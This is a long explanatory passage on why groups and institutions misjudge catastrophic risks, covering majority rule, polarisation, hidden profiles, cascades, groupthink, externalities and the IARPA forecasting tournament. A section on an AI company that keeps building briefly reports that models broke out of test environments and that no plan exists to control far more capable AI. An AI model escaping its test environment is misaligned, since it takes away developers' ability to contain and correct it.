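The 75% figure follows from Condorcet's theorem in reverse. When each member is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong, and the risk grows with the size of the group. Majority rule would lead 65% of three-member groups to the wrong answer and 98% of groups with 101 members. Kerr and colleagues compare this to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which will almost certainly produce more heads than tails over a thousand tosses.

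Majority schemes, or close relatives such as a two-thirds rule, have the widest experimental support. They describe how groups choose bets, form attitudes and reach jury verdicts. Something like the last row of the table happens when the wrong answer has the more persuasive arguments. In a 1990 experiment, Scott Tindale and colleagues tested people individually for the conjunction fallacy and then had them answer in groups of four. When two members had answered correctly on their own, the group answered incorrectly 69% of the time. When three had, it still answered incorrectly 58% of the time.

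This conflicts with the experiment described earlier, in which students made far fewer conjunction errors after talking in pairs or trios. The results may differ partly because those students wrote their own answers after the discussion, whereas Tindale's groups gave a joint answer. Across the studies in the review, groups made more conjunction errors than individuals on problems that most individuals got wrong, and fewer on easier ones. But most of the unpaid students in the other experiment erred when working alone, and discussion still helped them, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

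Framing can give a minority the same kind of advantage. In a 1987 study, trios chose between a safe option and a risky one. When the problem mentioned gains, a lone supporter of the safe option won over two opponents in five of six groups. When it mentioned losses, a lone supporter of the risky option won in six of eight. The pattern disappeared among trios that communicated by computer, perhaps because the persuasive argument was harder to convey. The samples are very small, but the results fit the idea that some biased arguments are more convincing than unbiased ones.

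The model also explains some cases in which groups seem to remove a bias. Suppose prejudicial newspaper stories raise the share of jurors who would convict by ten percentage points. If the share rises from 45% to 55%, the chance that a majority of eleven jurors votes to convict rises from 37% to 63%. If it rises from 5% to 15%, juries almost never convict with or without the stories, so the bias has little effect on verdicts.

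In a 1978 study by Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller, group discussion appeared to remove a bias. Mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did, but the difference disappeared after ten minutes of discussion in juries of twelve. Kaplan attributed this to the discussion having concentrated on the evidence. However, the evidence in these cases was either strong or weak, so majority rule would have produced the same result even if no juror had reasoned any better.

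### Group polarisation

Majority rule can enlarge a bias without changing anyone's mind, but discussion often changes minds too. In group polarisation, people who lean the same way move further in that direction after talking. Brauer et al. (1995) describe two early demonstrations. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that discussion strengthened French students' liking for Charles de Gaulle and their dislike of Americans. A year later, David Myers and George Bishop found that discussing race with people of similar attitudes widened the gap between more and less prejudiced groups.

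Polarisation also affects how much risk people accept. In *Wiser*, excerpted in Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie report that groups in early experiments became bolder after discussion. In later experiments, Taiwanese participants became more cautious on many of the same questions, and Americans did so on some questions, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The best predictor of the direction of the shift was the group's median view before discussion. Estimates of likelihood shift in the same way. On a scale from zero (no chance) to eight (certainty), a group with a median of six will usually end up at seven, and a group with a median of three at two.

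Sunstein, Hastie and David Schkade tested for polarisation among residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Groups of about six people from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder residents became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Participants recorded their views anonymously before and after the discussions, so they were not merely trying to impress their neighbours.

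The main explanation is that discussion gives members more arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose six members of a panel each know two reasons, unknown to the others, to think a risk is small, and all six know the same single reason to think it is large. If everyone speaks freely, each leaves with twelve reasons to think the risk is small and still only one to think it is large, although the panel as a whole has learned nothing new. People also adjust their stated views to keep the group's approval, and agreement makes them more confident, which removes the doubt that had kept their views moderate.

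The first two explanations predict different outcomes for an evenly split group. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, a study of such groups, points out that under a theory based on how people compare themselves with others, the two camps should move further apart. If people instead respond to new arguments, the camps should move closer together, because each side has arguments the other has not heard.

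Some arguments also have an advantage regardless of members' initial views. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. The juries systematically awarded higher damages than their median juror had favoured before deliberation. The researchers attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favours arguments for higher awards. A committee on catastrophic risk could have a similar asymmetry if its members find it easier to argue for prudence than for saving money, or the reverse.

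Polarisation is common but not inevitable. The political scientist James Fishkin runs "deliberative polls", in which a diverse group of citizens discusses public issues using briefing materials that set out the competing claims. Sunstein reported in 2000 that these groups do not polarise systematically, and attributed this to the setting. Polarisation is also not always an error, since it moves a group closer to the truth if the group already leaned that way, and further from it if the group leaned away.

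### Hidden profiles

Many groups, unlike the panel with twelve reasons on one side, do not hear everything their members know. In a problem called a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour one option, but the facts that individual members hold separately make another option better. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, built one around a fictional election for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. His two rivals each had four good points, eight neutral ones and four bad ones.

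When every student read the full descriptions, 15 of 18 groups of four chose candidate A. In other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, with a different two for each member. In one version, each member also read all of candidate B's good points and just one of his bad ones. The four members could have reconstructed the full profiles by sharing what they had read, and the experimenters had warned them that others in the group might have different information.

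Only five of the 21 groups in that version chose A. Support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. In another version, the descriptions divided the members between B and C, and two of 17 groups chose A. In all seven groups that chose A, at least two members had preferred him from the start.

The reason is partly probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members will come up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, a guide to decisions in companies, cites a study of over 500 mock jury trials where the experimenters never saw a juror volunteer information against their preferred verdict. Stasser and Titus found that after the discussion, students in the groups with divided information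 remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but not significantly more of his bad ones.

In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing shared facts than unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

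Disagreement may help to bring such facts out. Stasser and Titus expected this effect but found no sign of it in the groups divided between B and C. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, a larger experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues with 135 groups of three, did find that groups made better decisions when their members disagreed beforehand. Groups whose members all preferred the same inferior option hardly ever found the best one. A pandemic panel would be in a similar position if its members had all read the same reports and only one of them, an engineer, knew that a laboratory's air filters often fail.

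### Cascades

In an information cascade, people speak in turn, and the later ones follow the earlier ones instead of relying on what they know themselves. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory game in 1997. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*. The experimenter picked an urn in secret. Each player privately drew a ball, put it back, and publicly guessed which urn it came from. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

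Each ball points to the right urn two-thirds of the time. The first player guesses the urn her ball points to. If the second player's ball agrees, he makes the same guess. If it disagrees, the evidence is even, and we can suppose he trusts his own ball. Now suppose both have guessed the first urn and the third player draws a ball that points to the second. Two draws favour the first urn and one favours the second, so she does best to ignore her own ball and guess the first urn as well. The fourth player learns nothing from the third player's guess, so he faces the same choice, as does everyone after him.

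The first two balls are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. A long line of players therefore ends up in a wrong cascade one time in five. If 101 players voted secretly instead, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The players in a cascade reason correctly, but their guesses add no new evidence after the first few.

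A reputational cascade looks like an informational one from outside, but its members know or suspect that the others are wrong and go along to protect their standing. *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, an article by Sunstein and Hastie, argues that both kinds occur in large institutions as well as small groups, and can turn small mistakes into catastrophes. For example, if a third agency rates a pathogen as low-risk because two others already have, it may appear to confirm their judgement while adding no evidence.

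### Confidence without accuracy

After discussion, group members usually agree more and feel surer of their answer. Sunstein's *Group Judgments* (2005) cites experiments by Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez in which talking to others made people more confident in their decisions but did not improve the decisions. Collins describes a 1989 study by Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry in which groups estimated more accurately than individuals but were about as overconfident, because they also gave narrower ranges around their estimates. Nearly all participants (98%) ranked their group in the top half for accuracy.

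Kerr and colleagues report that groups are generally more confident than individuals, but that studies disagree on whether the extra confidence is excessive. Still, a minister who reads that a panel is unanimous and certain cannot tell from this whether it is right. Estimates that the members wrote down before they met would be a better guide to how uncertain the question is.

### Groupthink

The best-known theory of bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972 after comparing foreign-policy fiascos with successes. In groupthink, members seek unanimity instead of appraising the options realistically. Janis thought it most likely in a close-knit group that is cut off from outsiders and has a leader who makes his preference known. The danger grows if the group has no set procedure for gathering and weighing information, and little hope of finding a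 better option than the leader's.

According to the theory, such a group comes to feel invulnerable and morally right, explains away warnings, and sees its opponents as too evil or stupid to negotiate with. Members keep their doubts to themselves and press dissenters to conform, so the group seems unanimous when it is not. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the others. Janis predicted that these symptoms would lead to poor decisions, because the group would consider few alternatives and look mainly for evidence that supports the option it already favours.

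Laboratory studies support parts of Janis's account. In an experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2000, the more members had chosen the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information that supported it. This supports the link between like-mindedness and one-sided research, but close personal ties are also central to his account, and they are not the same as like-mindedness.

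The evidence on personal ties is mixed. In *Group Composition and Decision Making*, trios tried to solve a murder mystery. Trios of strangers did best when every member had all the evidence, but trios that included people who knew each other did better when each member held different clues. The second result is the opposite of what a simple reading of groupthink would predict. Sunstein and Hastie, however, report that investment clubs with close social ties lose a lot of money, while clubs whose members treat one another as colleagues do much better.

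Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, the theory's sharpest critics, argued in the 1990s that almost no direct evidence supported the full model and that researchers had wasted effort fitting their results into it. The textbook authors whom Collins quotes think the idea drew useful attention to the flaws of group decisions, but that research should move on to other models.

Groupthink is a weak theory, but the wider case against groups does not depend much on it. The students who picked the wrong candidate were in randomly assigned groups, and a cascade requires only that people speak in turn. If groups fail in these ways without close ties or a domineering leader, a ministry cannot protect itself just by avoiding close-knit teams.

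### What kind of task is an estimate of existential risk?

Defenders of groups reply that these failures depend on the task and the decision rule. In a 1938 experiment by Robert Thorndike, which Collins also describes, people answered questions alone and then discussed them in groups. The group was right 79% of the time when most members had been right, and 44% of the time when most had been wrong. Overall, the groups were right on 66% of questions, slightly more than the 62% that a simple majority vote would have got right.

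Collins (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser*, lists several biases that groups reduce, including anchoring. Groups also rely less on the availability heuristic, possibly because their members remember different examples. Collins cautions that many findings that groups worsen other biases rest on single studies.

According to the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's work, a group can be expected to adopt a correct answer, even if only one member supports it, when four conditions hold. The members must share a system for judging answers, have enough information between them and be able to recognise the right answer when they see it, and whoever has the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Arithmetic problems meet all four conditions. When the conditions aren't met, groups tend to adopt the majority opinion. Kerr and colleagues say many hiring, investment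 and foreign-policy decisions don't meet them, and expect groups to enlarge sins of commission in those decisions unless individual opinion is already lopsided.

A group's beliefs about its task may also matter. Stasser and Stewart's *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tested the idea that groups may overlook fewer of the facts known to only one member if they expect a demonstrable answer. Some groups thought they had enough evidence to solve a murder mystery, while others thought they could only judge who was the most likely suspect.

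An estimate of existential risk does not meet most of Laughlin's conditions. Panel members may all accept probability theory, but they share no method for turning records of laboratory accidents into the yearly chance of extinction. They also lack the information to settle the number, and a member who had the right number could not prove it to the others. Collins classes even ordinary forecasting as a judgement task, because one outcome cannot show whether a forecast of 30% was correct. Sunstein quotes a 1997 review by Daniel Gigone and Hastie, which concluded that groups tend to do about as well as their average member on such tasks.

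The table of decision schemes covers choices between two options, so it applies more directly to a vote on whether to fund a vaccine stockpile than to an estimate of a probability. When members give numerical estimates, a majority process pulls the group towards the most common answer. If opinions are spread evenly around that answer, the group's average does not move. But estimates of small probabilities are often lopsided, with many low figures and a few high ones, and a group that settled on the most common figure would end up below its members' average. Whether that makes the group more accurate depends on whether the high estimates come from alarmists or from the people who know most.

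Kerr and colleagues advise teaching people the principles of sound judgement for the parts of the problem where members can demonstrate an answer, such as comparing two budgets. Once most people reason correctly, majority rule makes a group more likely to do so than an individual. If training raised the share of people who reason correctly from 40% to 60%, the share of eleven-member groups that do so would rise from 25% to 75%.

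## The view that incentives matter more than errors of judgement

Many economists think a state or company may judge a danger correctly and still take too much risk, because most of the loss would fall on others. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. On this view, a better forecast will not stop a government that already knows the risk and accepts it on everyone else's behalf. Optimists and pessimists about groups, by contrast, both tend to assume that a bad decision comes from an error of judgement.

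Suppose a state is considering a research programme on dangerous viruses. The programme is worth 100 to the state and carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cause a worldwide loss of 100,000. The state would bear 5% of that loss, or 5,000, so its own expected loss is 50 and it proceeds. The world's expected loss is 1,000, ten times what the programme is worth to the state.

With these stakes, the state gains from proceeding if the chance of disaster is below 2%, but the world gains only if it is below 0.1%. Between those two figures, a state with perfectly accurate beliefs makes a choice that is bad for the world. Better forecasting changes the decision only when it moves the estimate across 2%. If the true risk is 1%, a state whose analysts had estimated 0.01% would still go ahead after correcting them. If they had wrongly estimated 3%, the state would cancel the programme, and the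 world would be better off.

Even in an extinction, which would kill its leaders too, a state with 5% of the world's people would suffer only 5% of the deaths. If the loss of future generations also counts, its present citizens would bear a much smaller share of the total loss.

The problem grows when several states face the same choice. Suppose twenty states, each bearing 5% of any loss, all run such a programme, and the disaster can happen only once. The chance of disaster is then about 18%, so each state gains 100 and expects to lose about 910. Yet a state that held back alone would give up 100 and reduce its expected loss by only 41. Each state therefore proceeds, and all end up worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all cooperated.

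### Why governments may spend too little on survival

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, applied this reasoning to extinction in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). In his model, the chance of extinction rises with the world's stock of dangerous capability, such as easier ways to design pathogens, and falls with its defensive capacity, such as disease surveillance. Companies and states have strong profit or strategic reasons to build the capability. They have less reason to build defences, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and to people not yet born.

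Leigh also describes human survival as a global public good. If one country pays to make its laboratories safer, every country benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. Future people have the most at stake, but they cannot vote, sue or buy insurance.

The absence of future people cannot be the whole explanation. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much a society should spend to reduce the existential risk from AI. In some versions, spending 1% of national income a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing, and in Jones's main version the figure is above 8%. If those figures are roughly right, people alive today would want far more protection for their own sake. Free-riding could explain why they don't get it, since each country would prefer that others paid.

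Domestic politics is another obstacle, because voters can see a government respond to a crisis but can't see a pandemic it prevented. Short terms of office make this worse. Suppose a network that detects new pathogens in sewage costs 30, works for twenty years and prevents an expected loss of 3 a year. Over its life it prevents expected losses of 60, twice its cost. A leader who has four years left and ignores everything after that counts only 12 and rejects the network. Parties and civil services last longer than leaders, which should reduce the effect, but only if they can influence the budget.

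Besides incentives, Leigh's list includes an ordinary error of belief, which is that policymakers may underestimate the risk of extinction. Incentives can produce such errors too. Leigh notes that a single voter gains almost nothing from studying existential risk, because one vote hardly affects a global problem. Millions of voters may therefore sensibly remain ignorant, and politicians who follow their opinions will act on poor information. Leigh does not measure in the lecture how much each mechanism contributes.

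### How groups play against other groups

If the incentive view is right, making a decision-maker more rational could make outcomes worse for everyone else. Laboratory games offer some evidence on this. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews about 25 years of experiments comparing individuals with groups whose members decided jointly and stood to gain or lose together. It concludes that groups usually come closer than individuals to the player of standard game theory, who calculates perfectly and cares only about their own payoff.

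The prisoner's dilemma is the game with the longest record of comparing groups with individuals. In nearly all the studies by Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues, groups defected, or chose the selfish option, more often than individuals did. Members may support one another in being greedy, fear that the other group will be greedy, or feel that nobody will hold them personally responsible. One experiment separated greed from fear by adding two games, one in which only greed gives a reason to compete and one in which only fear does. Groups were more competitive than individuals in both, and the difference was larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives apply.

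Talking to the other side greatly reduces competition between individuals but helps less between groups, because each group distrusts what the other tells it. A single member can also lead a whole group to defect, and in one study, a member who wanted to do so succeeded more than half the time.

Results from the other games are less uniform:

| Game | What the players decide | Groups compared with individuals |
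|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | One side proposes how to split a sum. If the other refuses, both get nothing | Offered less |
| Dictator | One side splits a sum and the other has no say | Trios gave less in one study, pairs gave more in another |
| Trust | One side sends money, which usually triples on the way. The other may send some back | Sent less in one study and returned less in two others |
| Centipede | Two sides take turns either to end the game or to pass and let the sum grow | Ended the game earlier, giving up larger gains |
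| Gift exchange | An employer sets a wage, then a worker chooses how hard to work | Employers paid less if they conferred by computer. Workers put in more effort if they conferred face to face |
| Public good | Several players decide whether to contribute to a benefit for all | Cooperated less |
| Guessing | Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for a fraction (often two-thirds) of the average | Started level, then moved faster towards zero, the logical solution |
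| Auction | Players bid for something of uncertain value | Overbid more in two studies, bid better in a company takeover experiment |
| Coordination | Players earn most if their choices fit together | Coordinated better and earned more |

Two further results go against the general pattern. Groups behaved no differently from individuals in a game about taxing another player's money. In a game where two producers choose their output in turn, groups that moved first strayed further from the theoretical prediction than individuals did.

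An experiment on shared resources comes closest to the situation of states. As the incentive view predicts, groups were less short-sighted than individuals when they had a resource to themselves, but competed harder than individuals when several users could draw on the same resource.

In this literature, though, "rational" can mean either reasoning correctly or acting in one's own interest, and the games often don't separate the two. A group that ends the centipede game early may have worked out the logic, or it may be less generous than an individual would be. In a version where the total sum stayed constant, groups showed both less altruism and fewer reasoning errors than individuals. Kugler and colleagues note that few studies measured what groups expected their opponents to do, so it is often unclear whether groups differed from individuals in their aims or their beliefs.

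The auction results also complicate the incentive view, because a bidder who overpays fails to serve even their own interests. Kugler and colleagues suggest that groups may become less rational than individuals in highly competitive settings. An arms race or a race to build a new technology is such a setting, so a state in one might run more risk than its selfish interests justify. That would be an error of judgement caused by competition, which the incentive view alone would not predict.

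Most of these games also involve small sums and players who have no further dealings with each other. States deal with one another for decades, and a state that cheats on one agreement may lose others, so cooperating can be in its own interest. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how groups tend to respond to a conflict of interest than of how severe the conflict between real governments is.

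### An AI company that fears extinction and keeps building

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to the danger surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than humans.

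Both companies had paused some of their work that summer after models broke out of test environments, but neither stopped developing new models. In November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a share offering that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Incentives are one explanation. If the company succeeds, its owners and staff collect much of the gain, while everyone on Earth shares the risk. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Money does not keep every employee from leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. But if the employees who find the risk unacceptable leave, the decisions will be made by those who accept it.

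Another possibility is that the people who run the company disagree with Hubinger. He gave a personal estimate, and a company has no single belief. If its directors think the risk is 1%, they may be continuing because of that belief rather than in spite of it. Marks said that concern rises with seniority, which counts against this reading, but he too was speaking for himself, and two people can be equally concerned while holding very different probabilities.

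The company's leaders may also think that stopping would not help. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, because that would leave the lead to whoever worries least. Suppose the risk would be 12% if a careful company withdrew and 10% if it stayed. Then staying is better for the world as well as for the company, even though 10% is an appalling risk. If the company's presence instead speeds up its rivals and raises the risk from 12% to 13%, staying does harm. The choice therefore depends on how much the company changes the risk, which Hubinger's figure does not measure. The belief that stopping would not help is also very convenient for anyone who wants to continue, and almost impossible to check, so a whole company could share an error about it.

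Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours established firms. Curi and colleagues think the warnings deserve to be taken seriously, because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened in months of conversations. Coxon had given up his shares and no longer stood to gain from exaggeration, which supports his sincerity but doesn't establish that the other insiders were sincere.

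We would expect alarmed employees and continued building under all four explanations, so the case doesn't help us choose between them. We could learn more from how a company behaves when rules also bind its rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he favours binding rules that would slow every company down, according to Nolan. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would want such rules, but so might a large company that hopes to burden smaller ones. Some coordination has begun. Headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* report a dialogue between the United States and China in September and a White House accord signed by six AI companies in October. We can learn little about a company's motives from such agreements unless they contain limits that require sacrifice and that outsiders can verify.

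### Treaties that change the incentives

Critics of the incentive view can point out that states have sometimes escaped such traps. The best-known example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments phased them out. Every UN member has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with non-members, and richer members help poorer ones pay for alternatives.

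The twenty states in the earlier example show why this can work. If all of them run the virus programme, each is about 810 worse off than if none does. A trade penalty of 60 on any state that proceeds would make each one hold back, whatever the others did. Even purely selfish states would therefore have good reason to sign a treaty with such a penalty. Groups may even be well suited to such treaties, because in the laboratory they coordinated better than individuals once their interests were aligned.

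But the ozone case was easier than most. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the United States stood to gain from cutting its own use even if no other country did. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its weapons programme. Dangerous AI and virus research offer larger private gains than spray cans did, and both are harder to monitor.

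Treaties also depend on accurate beliefs. If the twenty states thought each programme had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster, each would expect to lose about 10 from all the programmes together and gain 100 from its own, so none would see any reason to sign. Correcting that estimate could persuade all of them to negotiate, even though it would not persuade any state to hold back alone.

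### Where the three views part

These views can all be partly right about the same institution, but they imply different remedies. A government that wants to reduce existential risk could spend money on better forecasts, better-run committees, or inspections and penalties. Four disputes are relevant to which of these would do the most good.

If people mostly make the same errors about existential risk, adding members to a panel makes it look more authoritative without making it much more accurate.

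People also disagree about whether discussion mainly adds information or makes people conform. Either can bring a panel to agreement, so knowing that a panel agreed is less useful than knowing who changed their minds, and whether they did so because of new evidence or because they were in the minority.

It is also unclear whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to existential risk. People who are good at predicting elections or treaties a few months ahead may have general habits, such as revising their views in small steps, that would also help with a question about 2100. Or they may be good because they get quick feedback on familiar kinds of events, in which case their record is weak evidence of how well they can predict an event that has never happened. Which explanation is right matters a great deal when skilled forecasters and domain experts disagree about the risk of extinction.

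The incentive view depends on whether institutions act on what they know. Official records can mislead about this, because a ministry that has already decided to do nothing has a strong reason to record a low estimate of the risk.

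## Whether teams forecast better than individuals

Laboratory experiments on groups usually bring strangers together once, for a task whose answer the experimenters already know, whereas officials who assess dangers work with the same colleagues for years on questions that nobody can answer yet. A forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 came closer to the officials' conditions. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament to find better ways of predicting political events.

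### The IARPA tournament

Five research groups competed on the same questions, each with its own volunteers and method of combining their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. The project also ran experiments during the tournament, randomly assigning people to work alone or in teams.

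*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. Forecasters gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could revise their forecasts at any time.

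The researchers used the version of the Brier score that adds up both outcomes, so 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. They scored the forecast for each day and averaged the results. Suppose someone puts the chance that a treaty will be signed at 60% for 15 days and at 85% for the next 15, and the parties then sign it. The daily score is 0.32 for the first 15 days and 0.045 for the rest, so the average is 0.1825. Someone who had said 85% from the start would have scored 0.045.

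Volunteers needed a university degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, so the reward for accuracy was status. Leaderboards showed the top 10% of forecasters in each experimental condition, and people in teams could also see how their team ranked.

### Training, teams and selection

In the first year, some people forecast alone, some forecast alone but could see how other people's forecasts were spread, and some discussed the questions on a website in teams of up to 25. Some people in each condition also took one of two training modules, which lasted about 45 minutes. In the more effective module, they learned to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence.

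In the second year, teams had at most 15 members. The researchers also put 60 of the best first-year performers, about the top 2%, into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. The table gives average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the period a question was open.

| | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.34 |
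| Year 1, in a team | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Year 2, in a superforecaster team | – | 0.19 |

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* helps interpret these numbers. Someone who is always 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, scores 0.32. Untrained people working alone in the second year did about as well as someone who is always 73% confident and right 73% of the time. The equivalent figure is 83% for trained people in ordinary teams and 89% for superforecasters.

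Training lowered scores by 8% that year relative to untrained people working alone, working in a team lowered them by 18%, and the two together lowered them by 28%. Superforecasters scored 32% lower than trained members of ordinary teams.

People who could see others' forecasts did better than people who couldn't, and people who could also exchange reasons did better still. This counts against the idea that discussion mainly makes people conform. However, team members were also taught to criticise constructively and to hold one another to high standards of evidence, so exchanging reasons may not explain all of their advantage.

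Teams had their largest advantage shortly before a question closed. Among untrained people in the second year, being in a team lowered (improved) the score by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last. Starting later and revising more often did not fully explain the overall advantage, which remained when Mellers and colleagues allowed for both. But team members also shared news articles, and a team estimating the risk of extinction by 2100 would have much less relevant news to share.

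The scores of the first year's best forecasters did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had simply been lucky. These superforecasters also worked much harder than members of ordinary teams, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6.

On one question, the trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which was how often such events usually occurred in a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained individuals 1.31 (higher is worse), the same scores as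 constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have received.

The teams' forecasts were not necessarily mistaken, since events with a 15% chance sometimes happen. When a rare disaster strikes, careful forecasters will often look worse than careless ones who happened to give a higher probability.

### Teamwork or talent

Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, analysed forecasts by 982 people from the second and third years of the project. Some worked alone and others in teams of 12 to 15. Ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals, while the top teams, made up of superforecasters, did far better than both. The paper's conclusion that teams "far outperformed" individuals therefore fits only the top teams.

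Top teams might have done well only because their members were skilled. To separate the effect of teamwork from that of talent, Horowitz and colleagues compared forecasters who barely qualified for a top team with those who barely missed. To qualify, forecasters had to answer at least 45 questions in the first year and score in the top 2% of their experimental condition. Luck largely decided who landed just above or just below the cutoff, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. They modelled how first-year accuracy predicted second-year accuracy on each side of the cutoff, then measured the jump in second-year accuracy at the cutoff.

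An invitation to a top team improved later accuracy by 0.265 standard deviations of forecasters' scores on a question (standard error 0.035), or about a quarter of the typical spread between forecasters. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The analysis counts people who declined the invitation as invited, because dropping them would have left only the keenest volunteers in the invited group. The effect on people who joined is therefore probably larger.

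Talent cannot explain the jump, but several things besides discussion changed at the cutoff. People just below it stayed where they were, some alone and some in ordinary teams. Every top team received training, while only some of the others did. New members of top teams also gained a flattering title and unusually hardworking colleagues. Those who barely qualified joined teams where most members had better records, so they could improve by copying their teammates.

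The figure of 0.265 is best understood as how much a very good forecaster gains by joining a team of excellent ones. The small lead of the ordinary teams suggests that a ministry would gain less by putting its average analysts in a team.

### What the better teams wrote to one another

Forecasters could explain their reasoning in comments that their teammates could read. Members of top teams wrote longer first comments and commented more often on each question. They also kept writing after their first comment, which individuals and members of untrained teams rarely did.

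Members of top teams contributed more evenly to discussion. The most active member typically wrote three to six times as many comments as the average member. In the other teams, the ratio was eight or more on about half of the questions. In a team of twelve, a ratio of eight means one person wrote two-thirds of the comments. Teams in which more members commented forecast better, although the gain levelled off once about 40% of the team took part.

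Horowitz and colleagues analysed forecasters' written explanations using a statistical model that groups words into topics when they often occur together. One of the 45 topics covered references to teammates, such as thanking them or saying whose lead the writer was following. Two others covered analysis, such as sharing information or working out probabilities. In the top teams, explanations that combined the teammate topic with an analysis topic were associated with more accurate forecasts. Neither kind of writing helped much by itself. This suggests that members did best when they used their colleagues' work and added to it.

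The evidence on topics is weaker than the comparison at the cutoff. The researchers examined three of 45 topics, and one of the two combinations was significant only at the 10% level. Nobody assigned teams to write in a particular way, so good forecasters may write more, and a team that is doing well may enjoy talking. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether teams gained from new information or from better analysis of what they already had.

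### Size, diversity and agreement

The team scores above measure how accurate individual members were. A minister usually receives one figure from a group, and discussion could improve every member's forecast without improving that figure. The diversity prediction theorem shows that the error of the members' average does not change if discussion lowers their average individual error and their disagreement by the same amount.

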